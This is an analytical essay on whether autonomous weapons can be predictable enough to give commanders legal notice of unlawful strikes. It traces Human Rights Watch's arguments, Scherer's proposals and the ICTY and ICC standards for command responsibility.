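# Whether autonomous weapons can be predictable enough to give commanders notice of unlawful acts

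## Autonomous weapons, the rules of attack and the duty of commanders

Once activated, an autonomous weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets without a human operator carrying out those steps. A person still decides to switch it on, and usually decides where it will operate, for how long and against what sort of target, but does not choose the particular vehicle, radar or human being it will hit. Armed forces have used crude autonomous weapons, such as contact mines, for more than a century. Newer ones can move, search and classify what their sensors detect, and lawyers have long argued about who should be held responsible when one kills the wrong people.

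The commander is one person who might be held responsible for an autonomous weapon's unlawful acts. International criminal law can punish commanders for crimes their subordinates committed if they knew of the crimes or had information that gave notice of the risk. In their joint report *Mind the Gap* (2015), Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic asked whether weapons that choose their own targets would ever be predictable enough to give commanders that notice.

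### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Governments discuss these weapons in the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons (GGE), which works under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, contains a working description that the group has provisionally agreed on. It covers at least one weapon, joined with other technology in a "functionally integrated combination", that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator stepping in to perform those tasks. The description still applies if an operator has set the parameters of the target, which is important because someone nearly always sets them.

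On 4 September 2026 the GGE adopted a new formula, which covers weapons and components "operating together" that can do the same things in a way that results in loss of life. The lawyer Aurel Sari, in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), worries that this looser phrase could cover sensors and software that merely might contribute to an attack, but the group's chair maintained that the meaning had not changed. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the chair also stated for the record that the description covers a weapon if people give it a class of targets and it determines which members of the class to attack, but not if the planners have themselves picked out a particular enemy formation. None of this is binding yet, because the treaty's review conference in November 2026 ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons,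 as JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported.

Human Rights Watch was writing about a narrower category of weapons. Its term "fully autonomous weapon" covers weapons that select targets and use force without human input, as well as weapons under human supervision too limited to matter. It excludes weapons whose operators can really review and veto each strike. Under that definition, Human Rights Watch could state in 2015 that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist, and could treat automatic missile defences as only precursors.

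The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) uses a different definition. Its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) counts mines, close-in defensive guns and certain loitering munitions as autonomous weapons already in use. So a ship's defensive gun is an autonomous weapon, but not a fully autonomous one, if a sailor is watching and can switch it off. The same gun could arguably become fully autonomous, with no change to its hardware, if missiles came in too fast for the sailor to exercise any judgement.

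### Written rules and learned patterns

Neither definition specifies what kind of software selects the targets, though an engineer assessing predictability would probably ask about that first. In a rule-based system, people write the instructions. A programmer might specify that a ship's gun fires if an object approaches above a certain speed and on a certain heading. The standard example is the US Phalanx gun, which shoots at incoming munitions. Human Rights Watch described it as programmed to respond automatically to such threats. A pressure mine is the simplest case, with a single rule and no software.

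A learned system gets its responses from data. Developers give the software thousands of labelled images, say of tanks, tractors and trucks, and an automatic procedure adjusts its internal settings until its answers mostly match the labels. The developers do not write rules for recognising a tank. In most designs they then freeze the settings, so that the software used in the field is the software they tested. The most likely example in service is the Turkish Kargu-2, a small loitering munition that its maker, STM, has advertised as using machine learning to recognise targets. It is unclear to what extent any Kargu has attacked without an operator.

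Developers could also leave the settings unfrozen, so that the weapon keeps learning during the mission. There is no well-documented example of such a weapon in service. The ICRC thinks weapons whose functioning can change in this way after activation would likely be indiscriminate by nature, because no user could foresee how they would apply force. The GGE on LAWS text of December 2025 would have states prevent a weapon from significantly modifying its own mission parameters, including by real-time machine learning.

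Real systems mix these types. A weapon can use a learned image recogniser within hand-written rules about where and when it may fire, which makes it only partly rule-based.

### The rules of attack

A loitering munition is a small aircraft with a warhead. It circles over an area until its sensors find something that fits its target profile (the stored description of what to attack, such as a shape or a heat signature), then dives at it. Suppose a commander sends one to search 100 square kilometres for enemy armoured vehicles, and there is also a civilian truck in the area.

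The mission goes further than most current practice. According to the ICRC, armed forces mostly use autonomous weapons where civilians are absent, many of the weapons are fixed in place, and a human supervises almost all of them in real time. Armoured vehicles, however, are about as conservative a choice of target as possible.

The rule of distinction permits attacks only on combatants and military objectives, not on civilians or civilian objects. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage at the time. A tank qualifies by its nature, but a civilian bus carrying soldiers qualifies only by its use and stops qualifying when the soldiers get off. For this reason, the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged states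 to confine autonomous weapons to objectives that are military by nature.

That restriction would help settle whether a type of target is lawful, but it would do less to help the sensors identify one. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* gives the example of rocket launchers, which are military by nature, though that does not establish whether a sensor has detected a launcher or an ice-cream van. In the square, distinction would fail if, for example, the truck were carrying sheet metal, the software matched its outline to an armoured personnel carrier, and the munition dived on it.

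Weapons of every kind sometimes hit the wrong target, and this does not by itself mean that anyone has broken the law. For the ICRC, the legal fault lies in launching the attack. Activating a weapon against troop carriers is an indiscriminate attack if the user could reasonably expect civilian vehicles in the area to trigger it, or does not know what else might trigger it. A war crime also requires a person with a guilty state of mind.

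Proportionality applies even when the weapon has identified its target correctly. The rule forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck, in their study of customary law, found that it binds parties to civil wars as well as wars between states. The munition might correctly identify a personnel carrier when the truck has stopped beside it with a dozen civilians in the back. If the carrier has broken down and its crew has walked away, a dozen deaths would very probably be excessive. If it is about to fire on infantry in the open, lawyers could disagree. The expected harm and the military advantage can both change within minutes, and an image recogniser cannot weigh one against the other, even if it never mistakes a truck for a tank.

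Lawyers assess an attack by what the attacker could expect beforehand, whatever the outcome, and the usual test is what a "reasonable military commander" would have done. Human Rights Watch doubted that anyone could program such a judgement in advance, given how many situations a weapon might meet. There is also an old dispute over whether to weigh the military advantage of each strike or of the attack as a whole. The ICRC would count several strikes together only where they serve a common, limited object, such as destroying a single air-defence system. It would be hard to show that a munition attacking any armour it finds within a hundred square kilometres meets that condition.

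The duty to take precautions falls on the people who plan and carry out attacks. They must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means that limit civilian harm, warn civilians where circumstances permit, and call off an attack once it becomes apparent that it would be unlawful. Feasible means practically possible, taking into account both military and humanitarian considerations. If the commander has an hour-old report of displaced families driving through the square and a reconnaissance drone free to check, launching without checking is a failure of precautions, even if the munition then hits a tank. In the ICRC's view, a self-deactivation mechanism does not by itself satisfy the duty, and if another available weapon would have let a human intervene before the strike, the rules may require using that weapon instead.

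All these rules presuppose that somebody can assess the attack, but with an autonomous weapon it is not obvious when they can do so. The ICRC holds that each strike is an attack that begins at activation, while acknowledging that views on this diverge. On its view, the commander must be satisfied before launch that every strike the munition might make would be lawful, anywhere in the square and for as long as it stays in the air. Sari (2026) argues that the duty to verify attaches to the actual object that the weapon selects, so nobody can discharge it in full at activation. On either view, a commander who cannot say roughly what the munition will do will have difficulty complying with the law of attack, even before any question of prosecution arises.

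### Two routes to a commander's guilt

Direct responsibility is liability for one's own act. It covers the person who pulls the trigger and those who plan, order, instigate or help to carry out a crime. A commander who sends the munition into the square to kill the families on the road is directly responsible, and the weapon's autonomy is no defence. Human Rights Watch accepted this but argued that without such an intention a direct case would usually fail, because the commander would not have ordered the particular strike and would probably not have foreseen it.

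Command responsibility is liability for an omission. The prosecution must prove that a superior-subordinate relationship existed and that the superior had effective control, meaning the material ability to prevent or punish the crime. Formal authority alone is not enough. The prosecution must also prove that the superior knew or had reason to know that the subordinate was about to commit a crime or had already committed one, though courts and treaties word this test differently, and that the superior failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish it. The subordinate must also have committed a crime, which according to Human Rights Watch requires a guilty mind as well as an unlawful act.

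A captain who orders a platoon to shoot prisoners is directly responsible for the killings. Suppose instead that the captain gave no such order, but heard from a medic that the platoon was beating prisoners and did nothing. If the soldiers then kill a prisoner, the captain may be guilty through command responsibility, even without having wanted anyone dead.

With the munition, "the commander" can easily become shorthand for several people. The actual commander authorises the mission, sets its area, hours and type of target, and judges that the weapon suits the task. The operator loads the target profile and launches the munition, and may or may not have a video feed and a way to abort. The developer, quite possibly working years earlier and on another continent, wrote the rules or chose the training images, ran the tests, and decided how close a match has to be before the munition dives.

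Of these people, usually only the operator is the commander's subordinate. If the operator launches in order to kill civilians on the road, and the commander knew of the plan and let it happen, command responsibility applies as usual. The case is harder when the operator did the job properly and nobody meant to hit the truck, but the munition hit it anyway. No human subordinate has committed a crime, so command responsibility could apply only if the munition itself counted as the subordinate, the analogy that Human Rights Watch adopted.

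The relevant knowledge is also divided between the commander and the developer. The commander may know who is on the roads that morning but very little about image recognition. The developer is likely to understand the software but know little about the situation on the ground; Human Rights Watch noted that programmers might not understand the circumstances in which their weapon would operate. If the developer's tests showed that the software confuses trucks with personnel carriers in heavy dust, that result could well count as notice, but only if it reached the commander or the law expected the commander to ask for it.

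## The 2015 argument that commanders would lack notice

In *Mind the Gap*, Human Rights Watch gave the argument about notice barely two pages and offered it as a fallback. The report's main objection to command responsibility was that a machine cannot have a guilty mind, so it cannot commit the crime for which a commander would answer. Human Rights Watch argued that even if an unlawful strike by the weapon were enough without a guilty mind, prosecutors would still struggle because commanders would have trouble acquiring the knowledge the law requires.

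### From missing knowledge to missing liability

That knowledge can be actual or constructive. Constructive knowledge is what the law attributes to commanders because of the information they had.

Human Rights Watch thought a commander could know of an impending unlawful strike only if the weapon reported its chosen target before attacking. But if a person then reviews the target and can veto the strike, the weapon is no longer fully autonomous, so the argument depends largely on how "fully autonomous" is defined. With less supervision than that, Human Rights Watch was unsure how often commanders would know of an unlawful strike in advance, and doubted that they would have a real chance to stop it. Even a report from the weapon might not help. If the loitering munition's software mistakes a truck for an armoured vehicle and reports an armoured vehicle as its target, the commander learns that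 a strike is coming but not that it is unlawful.

Constructive knowledge was therefore likely to matter more. Human Rights Watch, relying on judgments of the Yugoslavia tribunal, set the threshold at information that puts the commander "on notice of the risk" of a subordinate's crime and is alarming enough to justify further inquiry. Commanders who receive such information must investigate and may be liable for failing to do so, but negligence in failing to obtain it does not by itself make them liable. Past offences by a particular group of subordinates may meet the threshold, although this depends heavily on the facts.

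A page later, in a passage on preventing crimes, Human Rights Watch wrote that the "very nature of autonomy" would make it difficult to predict a weapon's next attack in changing circumstances. It gave little support for this claim beyond its general doubt that anyone could program a machine for every situation. On this argument, commanders who cannot predict the attacks will often lack notice and escape liability.

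Unpredictable attacks do not by themselves show that commanders would lack notice. The captain who heard from a medic that the platoon was beating prisoners had notice without being able to predict which prisoner would die, or when. Human Rights Watch's conclusion follows only if commanders also lack more general alarming information, for example from tests, the manufacturer or earlier incidents, and if a weapon's unpredictability is not alarming in itself.

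### The four open questions

Human Rights Watch did recognise that general information might matter. It raised four questions about how the standard would apply to fully autonomous weapons:

1. If one weapon has acted unlawfully, does the commander have notice about that weapon alone, or about every weapon of its make, model or programming?
2. Does a failure of distinction, such as mistaking a civilian for a combatant, give notice that the weapon may also misjudge proportionality?
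3. Would the weapons be predictable enough to give commanders notice of the risk at all?
4. Would liability depend on how well the particular commander understood programming and autonomy?

It answered none of them. It concluded only that, "depending on the answers", a commander might escape liability.

Suppose a munition dived on a civilian bus in another sector last month and the commander has read the incident report. If notice extends to every munition with the same software, the commander has notice before the next launch. If it attaches only to the individual weapon, the commander can never get it from experience, because a loitering munition destroys itself in its first strike. The report may also contain no warning about how the munition behaves when it correctly identifies a personnel carrier with civilians standing beside it. If notice depends on the commander's own understanding,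 an officer who cannot follow a test report might be safer from prosecution than one who can, which would be an odd result.

A munition that regularly mistakes trucks for personnel carriers in heavy dust is quite predictable, and its commander has notice as soon as someone passes on the test results. Notice is harder to establish when a weapon fails rarely and in no pattern that anyone has found.

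Unanswered questions show at most that prosecutors could not count on proving constructive knowledge and that some commanders might go free, not that most would. Human Rights Watch writes in its summary that a commander would escape liability "in most cases", but that covers all its objections to command responsibility together. On knowledge alone, it writes that a commander "would not always" have sufficient reason or technological knowledge to anticipate a specific unlawful act. That is easy to accept, but it is also true of commanders of human soldiers.

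Human Rights Watch also worried that judges who know little about robotics might hesitate to question a commander who testifies that the weapon's behaviour was too unforeseeable for criminal liability. This is a plausible guess about judges, not a point of law.

### The period before anyone has notice

Human Rights Watch accepted that it would be unjust to convict commanders for acts they could not prevent because they did not know about them. But this leaves what it called an "accountability-free period" before any human has the duty, or even the ability, to stop the weapon. During that period, the weapon could repeatedly commit acts that would be crimes if a person did them with the required intent.

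On this account, a court can convict a human soldier who commits a crime even when no superior had any warning, and command responsibility only allows it to convict a superior as well. With a fully autonomous weapon, there is no soldier to convict, and nobody else is directly liable unless they deployed or designed the weapon in order to commit a crime. Even then, the operator and the programmers could each blame the other for the instructions that led to the strike.

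The contrast is convincing for murder but less convincing for mistakes. A soldier who honestly mistakes the civilian truck for a personnel carrier and fires on it has usually committed no war crime, so there may be nobody to convict then either. A munition's misidentification is much more like that mistake than like murder. Human Rights Watch therefore probably overstated how much criminal accountability would be lost if weapons replaced soldiers, although a soldier's superiors can at least ask what went wrong and discipline carelessness.

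How long commanders lack notice would depend partly on whether notice about one weapon extends to others. If it extends to every weapon with the same software, one credible report could give notice for a whole fleet. Even then, fifty munitions with the same fault could hit fifty civilian trucks in a morning, before anyone had read the first report. In enemy-held territory, it could take weeks to establish that a destroyed truck was civilian.

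Human Rights Watch doubted that commanders could always prevent further crimes, even once they had notice. The weapon's speed, one of the main reasons for having it, would make an attack hard to interrupt. A commander could decline to deploy the weapon, but Human Rights Watch thought that doing so when no crime was foreseeable would undermine the advantages of having it. No one could punish a machine afterwards, either. Commanders might also lack effective control, since lost communications, programming errors or mechanical faults could leave them unable to call off an attack. These practical obstacles would vary from case to case, but on Human Rights Watch's reading, the lack of an underlying crime rules out command responsibility for these weapons altogether, even for a commander who has ample notice.

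### "Who's to Blame"

In February and March 2016 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published a six-part series by Matt Scherer on responsibility for autonomous weapons. Scherer (2016), *Who's to Blame (Part 1)*, opens with an imagined version of Israel's Iron Dome missile defence that automatically fires back at launch sites and, the day after its deployment, hits a hospital in Gaza.

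Scherer (2016), in *Who's to Blame (Part 2)*, treated autonomy as the degree to which a weapon operates free from human direction, monitoring and control. In *Who's to Blame (Part 4)*, Scherer (2016) agreed with Human Rights Watch that there is an accountability gap, and argued that the more autonomous a weapon is, the harder it becomes to prove that a commander "knew or should have known" what it would do. On this view, the difficulty increases gradually as human supervision decreases, with no sharp line at full autonomy.

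The fourth post described the legal test as negligence and spoke of what a commander could foresee. After a lawyer commented on this, Scherer (2016), in *Who's to Blame (Part 5)*, distinguished foreseeability from notice. Foreseeability is a concept from American tort law, which decides who must pay for an injury. Command responsibility requires more, because the officer must have had actual information indicating a significant risk that the subordinate would commit "that type" of violation. Scherer cited no judgment for this standard, but if it is right, a history of misidentified targets would not give notice of disproportionate attacks, which would settle one of Human Rights Watch's open questions in the commander's favour.

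The fifth post also has the most detailed scenario of the series. An American general sends fifty autonomous weapons of the same model to a war in the Persian Gulf. One of them has already fought in cities in the Caucasus without incident. A major assigns it to a platoon in Sana'a, where a lieutenant who has lost several men to snipers orders it to strike any sniper nests it detects. The weapon fires a rocket-propelled grenade into a house, because houses with similar features had often held snipers in the Caucasus, and kills ten civilians. Soldiers familiar with the street would have known that the house was an unlikely nest, because glare from a nearby glass building reduces visibility when patrols pass. The general, the major and the lieutenant had all given similar orders before without trouble, so they had little apparent reason for alarm.

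Scherer argued that learning makes the weapons less interchangeable. A soldier trained on one M777 howitzer can operate any other. To understand a learning weapon equally well, an officer would need "type training" in how the model is programmed and how it learns, and "unit familiarity", meaning knowledge of what that particular weapon has learned in earlier operations. Unit familiarity could be very hard to acquire, because the weapon would collect masses of data and perhaps nobody could tell which parts would matter in the next battle. Scherer thought it would be difficult to say that an officer without both kinds of knowledge should have known what the weapon would do.

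This improves on Human Rights Watch's argument because it explains how an officer could know a model's record and still lack notice about a particular weapon. But it applies only to weapons that keep learning after delivery. If the developers have frozen the settings, as in most designs, fifty weapons with the same software are much more like fifty howitzers. By Scherer's reasoning, what an officer learns about one should then apply to the rest.

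The series ends with a proposal to change the law. Scherer (2016), in *Who's to Blame (Part 6)*, doubted that a ban on fully autonomous weapons would be adequate, partly because weapons with limited autonomy also carry serious legal risks. Scherer suggested that a more balanced rule might require continuous human monitoring and adequate means of control in combat. If the weapon then committed an illegal act, the law would presume that the commander responsible for supervising it was negligent, and the commander would have to rebut that presumption. Prosecutors would not have to prove notice. Scherer was wary of going further to strict liability, because several officers may shape one deployment and it would be hard to decide fairly how far up the chain of command to assign guilt. But a weapon supervised this closely would probably not be fully autonomous in Human Rights Watch's sense, so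 the proposal mostly does not address the case that the 2015 report was about.

### Human Rights Watch since 2015

Human Rights Watch has repeated the argument several times, with changes of emphasis, but has not resolved the four questions. A year after *Mind the Gap*, *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), a memorandum to diplomats, used the point about knowledge as a reason to require human control over individual attacks. Under such control, the commander would know about the decision-making process and could prevent unlawful attacks. States could also make it a crime to use any weapon without such control, whether or not it caused an unlawful act, so prosecutors would not have to prove that the commander had notice of one.

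Human Rights Watch's *Making the Case* (2016) has the strongest wording, with a heading that refers to "insurmountable legal and practical obstacles" to holding anyone responsible. The analysis under that heading is milder and repeats the 2015 statement that a commander "would not always" have sufficient reason or technological knowledge. It omits the four questions, so the heading sounds more certain than the original argument allowed. The analysis also adds that a commander weighing proportionality before deployment would have to rely on predictions from the programmer and manufacturer, who would be unlikely to anticipate every situation.

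Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) treats the operator as the weapon's commander and cuts the four obstacles to two: the difficulty of knowing in advance what the weapon will do, and the difficulty of preventing or punishing it. It again omits the four questions, along with the standard of alarming information. Its new reason for unpredictability is that nobody can currently trace the steps by which a deep learning system (a large learned system of the kind used for image recognition) reaches a decision, so operators "could not predict or prevent" harmful results. This inference is hasty, because people who cannot explain a system's decisions can still count its errors, and a high enough count would be alarming.

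In 2026 Human Rights Watch mostly discussed predictability as something that states should require. Its January *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) asked the GGE to restore deleted wording under which states would ensure that a weapon's effects were adequately predictable and explainable to those responsible for using it. *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), its June briefing about software that helps people choose targets, explicitly leaves autonomous weapons aside but treats unpredictability differently. It argues that attackers who use a means whose effects they cannot anticipate break the rules of attack, even if no civilian is harmed. Unpredictability therefore counts against the attacker, whereas in the 2015 argument it helped the commander escape liability. Both positions can be right, because a breach of the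 rules of attack is not automatically a crime.

In Human Rights Watch's 1 September statement, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Bonnie Docherty urged governments to preserve provisions that would make the weapons "predictable, reliable, traceable, and explainable", along with measures to promote accountability. She did not mention notice. Human Rights Watch reported in *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the group adopted a final text days later without the references to predictability.

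## What counts as notice in international criminal law

Human Rights Watch took its test for notice from the judgments of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), which closed in 2017. Another court might apply a different test. The three most important legal texts differ mainly in how they treat commanders who received no warning.

### The three standards

All three texts cover commanders who actually knew of the crimes. They differ over what can take the place of that knowledge.

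The oldest of these standards is in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The ICRC's *Article 86* (1977) reproduces the treaty's wording, under which a subordinate's breach does not absolve superiors of criminal or disciplinary responsibility if they "had information which should have enabled them to conclude" that the breach was under way or about to happen, given the situation they were in, and they failed to do everything feasible to prevent or repress it. This wording does not cover commanders who had no information, however little effort they made to get any.

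Article 7(3) of the ICTY's statute, which the UN Security Council adopted in 1993, applies to superiors who "knew or had reason to know" that a subordinate was about to commit a crime or had already done so. The tribunal's appeal judges decided that this does not cover commanders merely because they would have found out by doing the job properly. A commander who received no information is therefore not guilty under this standard, unless the ignorance was deliberate.

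Article 28(a) of the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that founded the International Criminal Court (ICC), applies to a military commander who "either knew or, owing to the circumstances at the time, should have known" of the crimes. It does not mention information, so on an ordinary reading a commander who received none can still be guilty if a competent commander in the same position would have found out. Article 28(b) requires more to convict civilian superiors, who must have known of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them. The contrast suggests that the drafters deliberately expected more of military commanders.

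The usual argument for accepting less than actual knowledge is that requiring it would let commanders protect themselves by not looking. ICC Forum's *Invited Experts on Responsibility Question* quotes the law professor Roger Clark, who called such a rule "an invitation to the commander to see and hear no evil". The argument gives some support to all three standards, but it also counts against the first two, because they still protect a commander who never asks.

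Human Rights Watch used the phrase "knew or should have known" in the summary of its 2015 report. It acknowledged in a footnote that treaties word the doctrine slightly differently, but did not consider whether the difference affects its argument. It probably does, since commanders are more likely to escape liability for lack of notice under the ICTY's test than under the ICC's.

### General information and the duty to find out

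The ICTY worked out its test in the *Čelebići* case, about a prison camp in Bosnia where guards killed and abused detainees in 1992. The prosecutors argued on appeal that superiors also have "reason to know" when they lack information only because they seriously neglected their duty to obtain it. The ICTY rejected this in its appeal judgment of February 2001. Article 7(3) punishes superiors who fail to act despite what they know, and does not make neglecting to learn more a separate offence. A commander who never sets up a system for monitoring subordinates may face military discipline, but not necessarily criminal liability.

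The judges made an exception for commanders who had the means to find out and deliberately refrained from doing so. A court may presume that such a commander knew, for example when an officer has told staff to stop forwarding incident reports.

The prosecutors had relied on trials after the Second World War, in which courts sometimes spoke of a commander's duty to know. The appeal judges found that in these cases the accused had always received some warning. General Yamashita's troops had committed widespread atrocities in the Philippines for almost a year, so he must have had notice. Field Marshal List had received reports of unlawful killings. The industrialist Roechling had inspected his own plants and must have seen the prisoners' uniforms. The judges' reading is fair, though the older cases are less consistent than it suggests. The UN War Crimes Commission, which reviewed them at the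 time, thought that some courts may have treated having the means of knowledge as equivalent to knowledge, and wrote that the law awaited "further elucidation". The judges also relied on the drafting of Additional Protocol I, because the conference that adopted it had rejected a broad "should have known" standard.

The ICTY insisted that a commander must have had some information, but it required very little of that information. It can be written or oral, and it need not describe any particular crime, past or future. For example, the judges wrote that a commander who hears that some soldiers have a violent or unstable character, or were drinking before a mission, "may be considered as having the required knowledge". They also cited an ICRC commentary that lists the tactical situation and the troops' level of training as possible sources of notice. Most soldiers who drink before a mission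 presumably commit no war crime, so the judges cannot have meant that the information must make a crime likely.

In *Čelebići*, the judges held that the information needs only to "have been provided or available to the superior", so the commander does not need to have read it.

The trial judges in the case of Tihomir Blaškić, who commanded Croat forces in central Bosnia, held that ignorance is no defence when it results from negligence in carrying out a commander's duties. On appeal, the prosecutors conceded that this went too far. The ICTY's July 2004 appeal judgment corrected the error and confirmed that a superior is liable only if information that would have given notice "was available to him". The judges used "available" to mean in the commander's possession, but a document can be available on request to someone who has never possessed it. If the word covered everything a diligent commander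 could have obtained, it would reimpose the duty to find out that the judges had just rejected. The safer reading is that the information must have come within the commander's own reach, for example in files at headquarters.

The International Criminal Tribunal for Rwanda had already warned judges against describing command responsibility as negligence, and the ICTY judges in *Blaškić* adopted the warning. The IRMCT, which took over both tribunals' remaining work, collects passages from their judgments in *Had reason to know standard*. In one passage, from the 2002 *Bagilishema* appeal, the Rwanda tribunal's judges distinguished information about the general situation in the country from general information that the accused's own subordinates might commit crimes. Only the second gives notice; otherwise, all officers in a brutal war would be on notice of any crime their subordinates committed.

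### Notice of a graver crime

Milorad Krnojelac ran a prison in the Bosnian town of Foča for fifteen months in 1992 and 1993. The trial judges found that he knew guards were beating Muslim detainees. They convicted him as a superior for cruel treatment and inhumane acts, but acquitted him of torture. Torture requires a prohibited purpose, such as punishing the victim or extracting a confession, and except for one beating he had watched, the judges were not satisfied that he had reason to know the guards had such a purpose.

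In September 2003, the ICTY's appeal judges refused to accept that notice of beatings is automatically notice of torture, which is what they understood the prosecutors to be arguing. When a graver offence has all the elements of a lesser one plus another, notice of the graver offence requires some information about the additional element too. For torture, the information can be general, but it must alert the superior to the risk that guards are beating people for a prohibited purpose.

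The appeal judges still convicted Krnojelac of torture. He had seen a guard beat Ekrem Zeković, a recaptured detainee, evidently to punish him for trying to escape. He knew that the detainees were in the prison because they were Muslim. Guards often beat detainees during the frequent interrogations or for breaking minor rules. The trial judges had thought that one beating could not put him on notice of other acts of torture, but the appeal judges thought it could, at least together with the rest of what he knew.

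The appeal judges also held him responsible for murders at the prison. He knew of one suspicious death, and a detainee had told him about beatings and disappearances. In a passage that IRMCT reproduces, the judges in a later case understood this ruling to mean that the information as a whole was alarming enough to require at least an investigation.

So a captain who hears from a medic that the platoon is beating prisoners has notice of cruel treatment, but does not automatically have notice that someone will be killed. If a prisoner also disappeared without explanation, the captain might have that notice too. The rule also gives some support to Scherer's claim that an officer must have information about "that type" of violation. But *Krnojelac* shows that judges can readily infer the missing element from the surrounding facts.

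### How likely the crime must seem

Pavle Strugar, a Yugoslav army general, ordered an attack on Srđ, a hill above Dubrovnik, on 6 December 1991. During the attack, his forces shelled Dubrovnik's Old Town for more than ten hours. According to IWPR's *Strugar Sentence Slashed on Appeal*, two civilians died and two were injured.

The trial judges found that before the attack began, Strugar had reason to know of a risk that his forces would shell the Old Town. They called this "a real and obvious prospect" and "a risk that was not slight or remote". They still held that this was not enough, because he had no notice of a "substantial likelihood" of unlawful shelling. They found him responsible only for what he failed to do after the attack began.

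In *Strugar* the ICTY (2008) held that this was an error of law. The information has to be "sufficiently alarming" to put the superior on notice that subordinates might commit crimes, and to justify further inquiry, but it does not have to show a strong risk. The appeal judges therefore found that Strugar had the required knowledge from midnight, hours before the shelling. He knew that his forces had shelled the Old Town without authority in October and November, and that a unit suspected of taking part in November was back near Srđ with its artillery. He also knew that earlier orders against shelling the Old Town had failed and that nobody had faced consequences. He should have checked whether his subordinates understood those orders and intended to obey them.

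The prosecutors had pointed out that a commander who orders an attack while aware of a substantial likelihood of crimes can already be guilty of ordering those crimes. If command responsibility required the same degree of risk, as it did under the trial judges' approach, it would add little for commanders who launch attacks. After *Strugar*, a commander can have notice even when the risk was too low to convict them of ordering the crimes.

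Past crimes help to establish notice but do not establish it automatically. Amir Kubura, a Bosnian army commander, did not punish his troops for plunder he knew they had committed in one area in June 1993. As the ICTY recounts in *Strugar*, the judges in Kubura's appeal did not accept that this alone gave him reason to know of later plunder in another town, but they found that orders he received that November were alarming enough to put him on notice. A failure to punish can also make further crimes more likely, because subordinates may take it as permission.

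None of these judgments sets a numerical threshold for the risk. The test is whether the information called for further inquiry, which seems likely to depend on the possible harm as well as its probability. The trial judges in *Strugar* noted that the consequences of more illegal shelling were serious enough for a cautious commander to consider an explicit order against it. The threshold can reasonably be low because notice at first requires only an inquiry. It does not oblige a commander to cancel every operation that carries some risk of a crime.

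### What the International Criminal Court has said

The ICC has interpreted "should have known" mainly in the case of Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician and militia leader whose troops murdered, raped and pillaged in the Central African Republic in 2002 and 2003. The pre-trial judges who confirmed the charges in June 2009 wrote that the Rome Statute's standard, unlike the ICTY's, requires a commander to take active steps to find out what the troops are doing, whether or not any information has reached the commander, and covers a commander who was merely negligent in failing to learn of the crimes. They added that the kinds of evidence used at the ICTY could still help decide whether a commander should have known.

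The judges did not have to apply this interpretation to Bemba. According to Just Security, they gave notice during the trial that they might consider "should have known" as an alternative to actual knowledge. In March 2016, however, they found enough evidence that Bemba had actually known of the crimes and convicted him on that basis. His lawyers argued in the *Prosecutor v Jean Pierre Bemba Gombo Appellant Brief* (2016) that the judges had conflated the two standards and that the facts did not support a finding of actual knowledge.

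The ICC's *Judgment on the appeal of Mr Jean-Pierre Bemba Gombo*, delivered in June 2018, did not settle what counts as notice. A majority acquitted him, with two judges dissenting. *New court same division*, an article on the case, notes that the majority dealt mainly with whether he had taken all necessary and reasonable measures, not with the other disputed elements of command responsibility. A heading in a separate opinion published by the ICC calls "known" and "should have known" fundamentally different, but a separate opinion does not bind later judges.

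Since then the court has cited article 28 in arrest warrants, including those of June 2024 against Sergei Shoigu and Valery Gerasimov over strikes on Ukraine's power grid. A warrant requires only reasonable grounds to believe that the suspect is responsible, so it cannot settle what a commander should have known. The 2009 decision remains the court's clearest statement on the "should have known" standard, but it came from pre-trial judges, and the trial judges later did not need to apply that standard.

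The two standards may also be closer in practice than their wording suggests. In *Čelebići*, the ICTY observed that once general information obliges a commander to inquire further, its test is not materially different from the "should have known" test of certain post-war judgments. This observation applies only to a commander who has received some warning.

### A test report about trucks at dusk

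Suppose testers find that a loitering munition mistakes 4% of civilian trucks for armoured vehicles at dusk, and record this in a report. The commander later sends the munition out at dusk to search a hundred square kilometres crossed by a busy road. It dives on a truck and kills the family inside.

Here we assume, as Human Rights Watch did when it discussed knowledge, that the munition counts as a subordinate and its strike as a crime. This simplifies the knowledge test by setting aside the subordinate's intent. For crimes that require a specific intent, such as genocide, the tribunals required the superior to have had reason to know of that intent, and a munition has none.

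With the assumption in place, the likely findings on knowledge are these:

| Standard | Report read | Report delivered but unread | Report never sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additional Protocol I, article 86(2) | Notice as the ICTY read the article; doubtful if taken literally | The same | No notice |
| ICTY, "had reason to know" | Notice | Probably notice | No notice, unless the commander deliberately avoided the report |
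| Rome Statute, "should have known" | Should have known | Should have known | Depends on whether a competent commander would have obtained the report |

A commander who has read the report does not have actual knowledge of the strike, because a four per cent chance of error is only a risk and the munition might well have found a tank first. But the risk grows with traffic. If ten civilian trucks pass under the munition's sensors, the chance that it misidentifies at least one is about a third. With fifty trucks, it is nearly nine in ten. Both figures assume the errors are independent and the munition does not attack something else first. On a busy road, the risk of misidentification is easily "a risk that was not slight or remote", which was enough in *Strugar*. If the commander sends the same munition over empty desert at noon, the report gives little reason for alarm.

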